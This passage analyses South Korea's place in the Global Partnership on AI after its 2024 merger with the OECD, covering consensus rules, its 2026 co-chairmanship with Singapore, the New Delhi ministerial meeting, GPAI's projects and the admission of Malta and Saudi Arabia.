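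The best example of a practical effect is at Sama, a firm in Kenya and Uganda whose staff label data for AI systems. GPAI's experts worked with Fairwork, a project at the Oxford Internet Institute, to apply their principles for fair work there. They reported significant improvements in pay, contracts and working conditions. These results should be read with some caution because the people who ran the work also judged it, but an outsider could check the changes.

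## South Korea's role since the merger with the OECD

GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 after its members failed to agree on a permanent home for the secretariat. The merger left South Korea with fewer separate duties and more power to block decisions. In 2026 South Korea became co-chair for the first time, alongside Singapore.

### Why GPAI merged

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a replacement without success, then extended the agreement to 30 June 2024. GPAI recounts this in its concept note on the merger but does not explain why the talks failed.

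A working group that began with 18 interested members met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March, it gave the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its governing bodies and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a single partnership with the OECD and keep the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the partnership that day. The concept note does not list the 18 members, so it is unclear whether South Korea helped prepare the options.

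The partnership meant that GPAI would need no new hosting agreement under the OECD's financial rules, and that the OECD would no longer run two overlapping secretariats. The main worry seems to have been that countries outside the OECD would become junior partners. One unnamed member asked for clearer wording on equal treatment and control of the budget, and GPAI added it.

The Executive Council approved the final text on 26 June. Ministers then had until 28 June to comment, and silence counted as approval. South Korea accepted the merger, but it may have done so without replying.

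### What changed for South Korea

The merged GPAI began with 44 member countries and the EU, up from 29 members. It included every OECD country, plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. South Korea already belonged to both organisations, so it did not gain a seat. If anything, it lost a small advantage over India and Singapore, which now have the same standing as OECD members in all GPAI business.

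The larger change is that the Plenary, now the main working body, decides by consensus, either at a meeting or in writing. The other members can no longer outvote a government that objects, so any member, including South Korea, can block a new member, a work programme or a report on its own.

Governments also have more control over what GPAI publishes. A report needs the Plenary's approval before it can carry the GPAI and OECD logos. Experts may still run projects outside the agreed programme under a related brand, but members have three weeks to comment and GPAI's budget does not pay for the work.

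South Korea no longer owes a separate share of the secretariat's costs. The money comes mainly from the OECD's core budget, to which all OECD countries contribute, and members outside the OECD each pay EUR 20,000 a year. Fees from today's eight non-OECD members would total EUR 160,000, about a tenth of what the old equal shares would have raised. Payment is therefore a much less useful test of South Korea's commitment than it was when the science ministry had a GPAI bill to pay.

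South Korea gained a temporary place on the Steering Group, which prepares proposals for the Plenary but makes no decisions. For the rest of 2024, the group consisted of the governments on GPAI's old Steering Committee and those on the bureau of the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance. South Korea qualified through its place on the OECD bureau. The Plenary has chosen the group's members each year since. It is unclear whether South Korea kept a seat in 2025, but it has one in 2026 as co-chair.

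The merger also increased the number of South Koreans formally counted as GPAI experts. GPAI combined its experts with the OECD's ONE AI network, so South Koreans who had advised only the OECD could now count as GPAI experts without the government nominating anyone. Comparisons of expert numbers before and after 2024 have to allow for this.

South Korea would now find it harder to contribute by funding an Expert Support Centre, as Japan has, because the concept note includes no plans for more of them, though GPAI could reconsider. It can still designate a national AI institute to take part in the experts' work, at its own expense.

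### Whether GPAI can still expel a member

The concept note has no procedure for expelling a member. The new structure lacks the bodies that could open a review under the 2022 rules, and the old two-thirds vote fits badly with a partnership that works by consensus. If expulsion now needed every member's agreement, the accused member could presumably block it.

GPAI operates under the OECD's rules of procedure, which might offer another route, but the concept note does not identify one. Members could also write a new expulsion rule, but they would all have to agree to it, including any government that feared being expelled under it.

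One sign of a continuing duty appears on the OECD's page *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, which states that countries seeking to join must "meet and sustain" three conditions. They must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show a proactive role in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, and show that they can nominate knowledgeable experts. The page does not specify who would check whether a country was sustaining these conditions, or what would happen if it was not. Because the wording covers new applicants, it may not apply to a founder such as South Korea.

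### The 2026 co-chairmanship

Under the merger rules, the Plenary chooses the next year's chair or co-chairs by consensus at its last meeting of the year, so it presumably chose South Korea and Singapore in late 2025. There appears to be no public record of the decision, so it is hard to know whether South Korea campaigned for the post, took it as a favour or had any competition.

The co-chairs lead all three governing bodies: the Plenary, which meets at least twice a year; the Steering Group, which may meet monthly; and the ministerial Council. They cannot overrule other members. Their influence comes mostly from preparing agendas and finding wording that everyone can accept, and outsiders see very little of that work.

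The co-chairs are also supposed to host and pay for the Council's meeting, at home or at the OECD in Paris, although the rules allow other arrangements. In 2026 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology hosted it in New Delhi, alongside the India AI Impact Summit. South Korea and Singapore may have shared the cost, but without evidence of that, South Korea should get credit for chairing the meeting, not hosting it.

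### The Council meeting of 20 February 2026

The Council meeting was closed to the public and lasted two and a half hours, according to the programme in *Revisit the OECD.AI Observatory’s activities at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Bae Kyunghoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, co-chaired it with Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information. This is much firmer evidence of South Korean ministerial participation than exists for GPAI's earlier summits.

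Bae called on governments to go beyond discussing AI's potential and "seek responsible use and generate tangible outcomes", according to IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026). Bae also described South Korea's progress in expanding computing infrastructure and developing data and talent. DigitalToday (2026) adds practical trials of AI to that list and reports that Bae offered to share these efforts with other countries. The reports do not mention a budget, date or recipient for the offer, so it would be difficult to hold South Korea to it.

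*Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Chairs GPAI Ministerial Council Meeting in India* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026), which relied on South Korea's science ministry, reports that participants agreed on the importance of making AI systems more accountable, securing stable computing infrastructure and strengthening governments' capacity to carry out policy. The co-chairs' joint summary, published by GPAI (2026), does not record this agreement. Ministers may well have made these uncontroversial points, but the only evidence of a shared view comes from one of the two chairs.

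Bae also held bilateral meetings during the trip. Bae and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, exchanged views on hosting an AI summit and chairing GPAI, and explored cooperation on international AI standards. Bae also met Michael Kratsios, who set out Washington's terms for joining GPAI in 2020 and now directs the White House's science office. They discussed a technology agreement between South Korea and the United States, which is separate from GPAI's work.

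The Council meeting ended with a summary by its chairs and apparently no declaration by its members. The latest text listed in *GPAI Declarations* is from Belgrade in December 2024. Chairs can usually issue a summary on their own authority, while a declaration needs the members' agreement. The New Delhi summary is good evidence of what South Korea and Singapore were willing to endorse, but it created few if any new commitments.

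### The projects and who is working on them

The summary lists six key projects that ministers highlighted for GPAI's future work:

- **Better evidence:** track more national policies, and add live data on computing capacity and AI investment.
- **The Hiroshima reporting framework:** make it easier for AI developers to report on how they follow the Hiroshima Process's voluntary code of conduct, and persuade more of them to do so.
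- **New developments:** continue to analyse emerging forms of AI, including agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.
- **A catalogue of tools:** collect more open-source software for making AI trustworthy.
- **An AI Policy Toolkit:** help governments, including those outside GPAI, to benefit from AI.
- **Particular industries:** study AI's effects on agriculture and other priority sectors.

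Most of this is the kind of work the OECD did before the merger. The practical research and pilots that GPAI's founders wanted appear mainly in an update from the three centres that Canada, France and Japan fund.

The list does not assign projects to countries, set deadlines or give budgets. The events around it give a better idea of which countries are involved. On 17 February, Japan's communications ministry co-hosted a session on the Hiroshima framework with the OECD, Infosys and Microsoft. The UK AI Security Institute co-hosted another session that day, where the OECD opened its call for open-source tools. The Netherlands and the OECD held a session on AI in food systems on the afternoon of the Council meeting.

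In March, officials and experts from Southeast Asia also attended a workshop on the toolkit. The governments of Japan and the United Kingdom supported the workshop, according to NICT (2026), the Japanese research institute that houses GPAI's Tokyo centre. The visible work in early 2026 came from the OECD and other members. South Korea's visible role was to chair, and it is not named as a host or sponsor of any of these events, though it may have contributed in other ways.

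Less information is available about the rest of the year. The Plenary should have met at least twice in 2026, but no agenda or record of those meetings appears to be public. Without one, readers cannot tell how far the co-chairs pushed the six projects or which projects produced results by December. The Plenary is supposed to choose the 2027 chairs at its last meeting of 2026, and the rules in the concept note do not forbid the current co-chairs from serving a second year.

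### Malta and Saudi Arabia

The summary names Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members, which brought GPAI to 46 countries and the EU. The Plenary decides on membership and the Council endorses its decisions, so the Plenary had probably approved both countries before the Council met. Neither the summary nor the OECD's membership page gives the date of the Plenary's decision. IANS still counted 44 countries on 20 February, which suggests that the news was recent but does not date the decision. If the Plenary decided in 2025, it did so before South Korea took the chair.

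Saudi Arabia is the harder case under GPAI's own conditions. An applicant must show that it advances responsible AI "grounded in human rights", both at home and abroad. GPAI's 2021 guide suggested consulting Freedom House's freedom score, and Freedom House has rated Saudi Arabia "Not Free" for many years. The founders had also committed themselves to "shared democratic values", a phrase that is hard to apply to an absolute monarchy. Existing members saw the application, but the summary does not explain how Saudi Arabia satisfied them.

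The co-chairs argue for growth because more countries and regions should help to shape a common approach to AI. The argument has some merit, since a partnership limited to like-minded democracies would have little influence on how AI develops elsewhere, and a government that joins has at least endorsed principles that others can cite against it. But the summary calls for expansion "on the basis of shared values", so wider membership was not meant to replace the conditions for joining. Those conditions matter more because there is no clear way to expel a member, and admission may be the only point at which the others have real leverage.

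Admitting the two new members required consensus, so any member could have blocked it. South Korea therefore either supported the admission or chose not to object. That alone would not show enthusiasm, especially if the Plenary decided in writing. However, South Korea then publicly endorsed the result by co-signing a summary that presented the new members as a sign of GPAI's "growing relevance and influence".

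### GPAI among South Korea's other AI forums

GPAI is one of several forums where South Korea seeks influence over AI, and probably not the most important to it. The country hosted the second international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, after the United Kingdom's and before France's, according to The Asia Business Daily. In October 2026, the president of the UN General Assembly named South Korea's UN ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, as a co-chair of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

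South Korea's national AI action plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), puts an initiative in APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, first in its AI diplomacy. Its list of the main forums in which the foreign ministry should promote South Korean proposals names the UN, APEC, the G7, the G20, the OECD and the AI summits, but not GPAI. The plan later names GPAI, alongside the OECD and G7, as a channel through which the foreign ministry should lead the creation of global AI safety norms by the end of 2026. That is an ambitious target for a partnership the United States joined on the understanding that it would not set standards. Neither passage mentions that South Korea was chairing GPAI that year.
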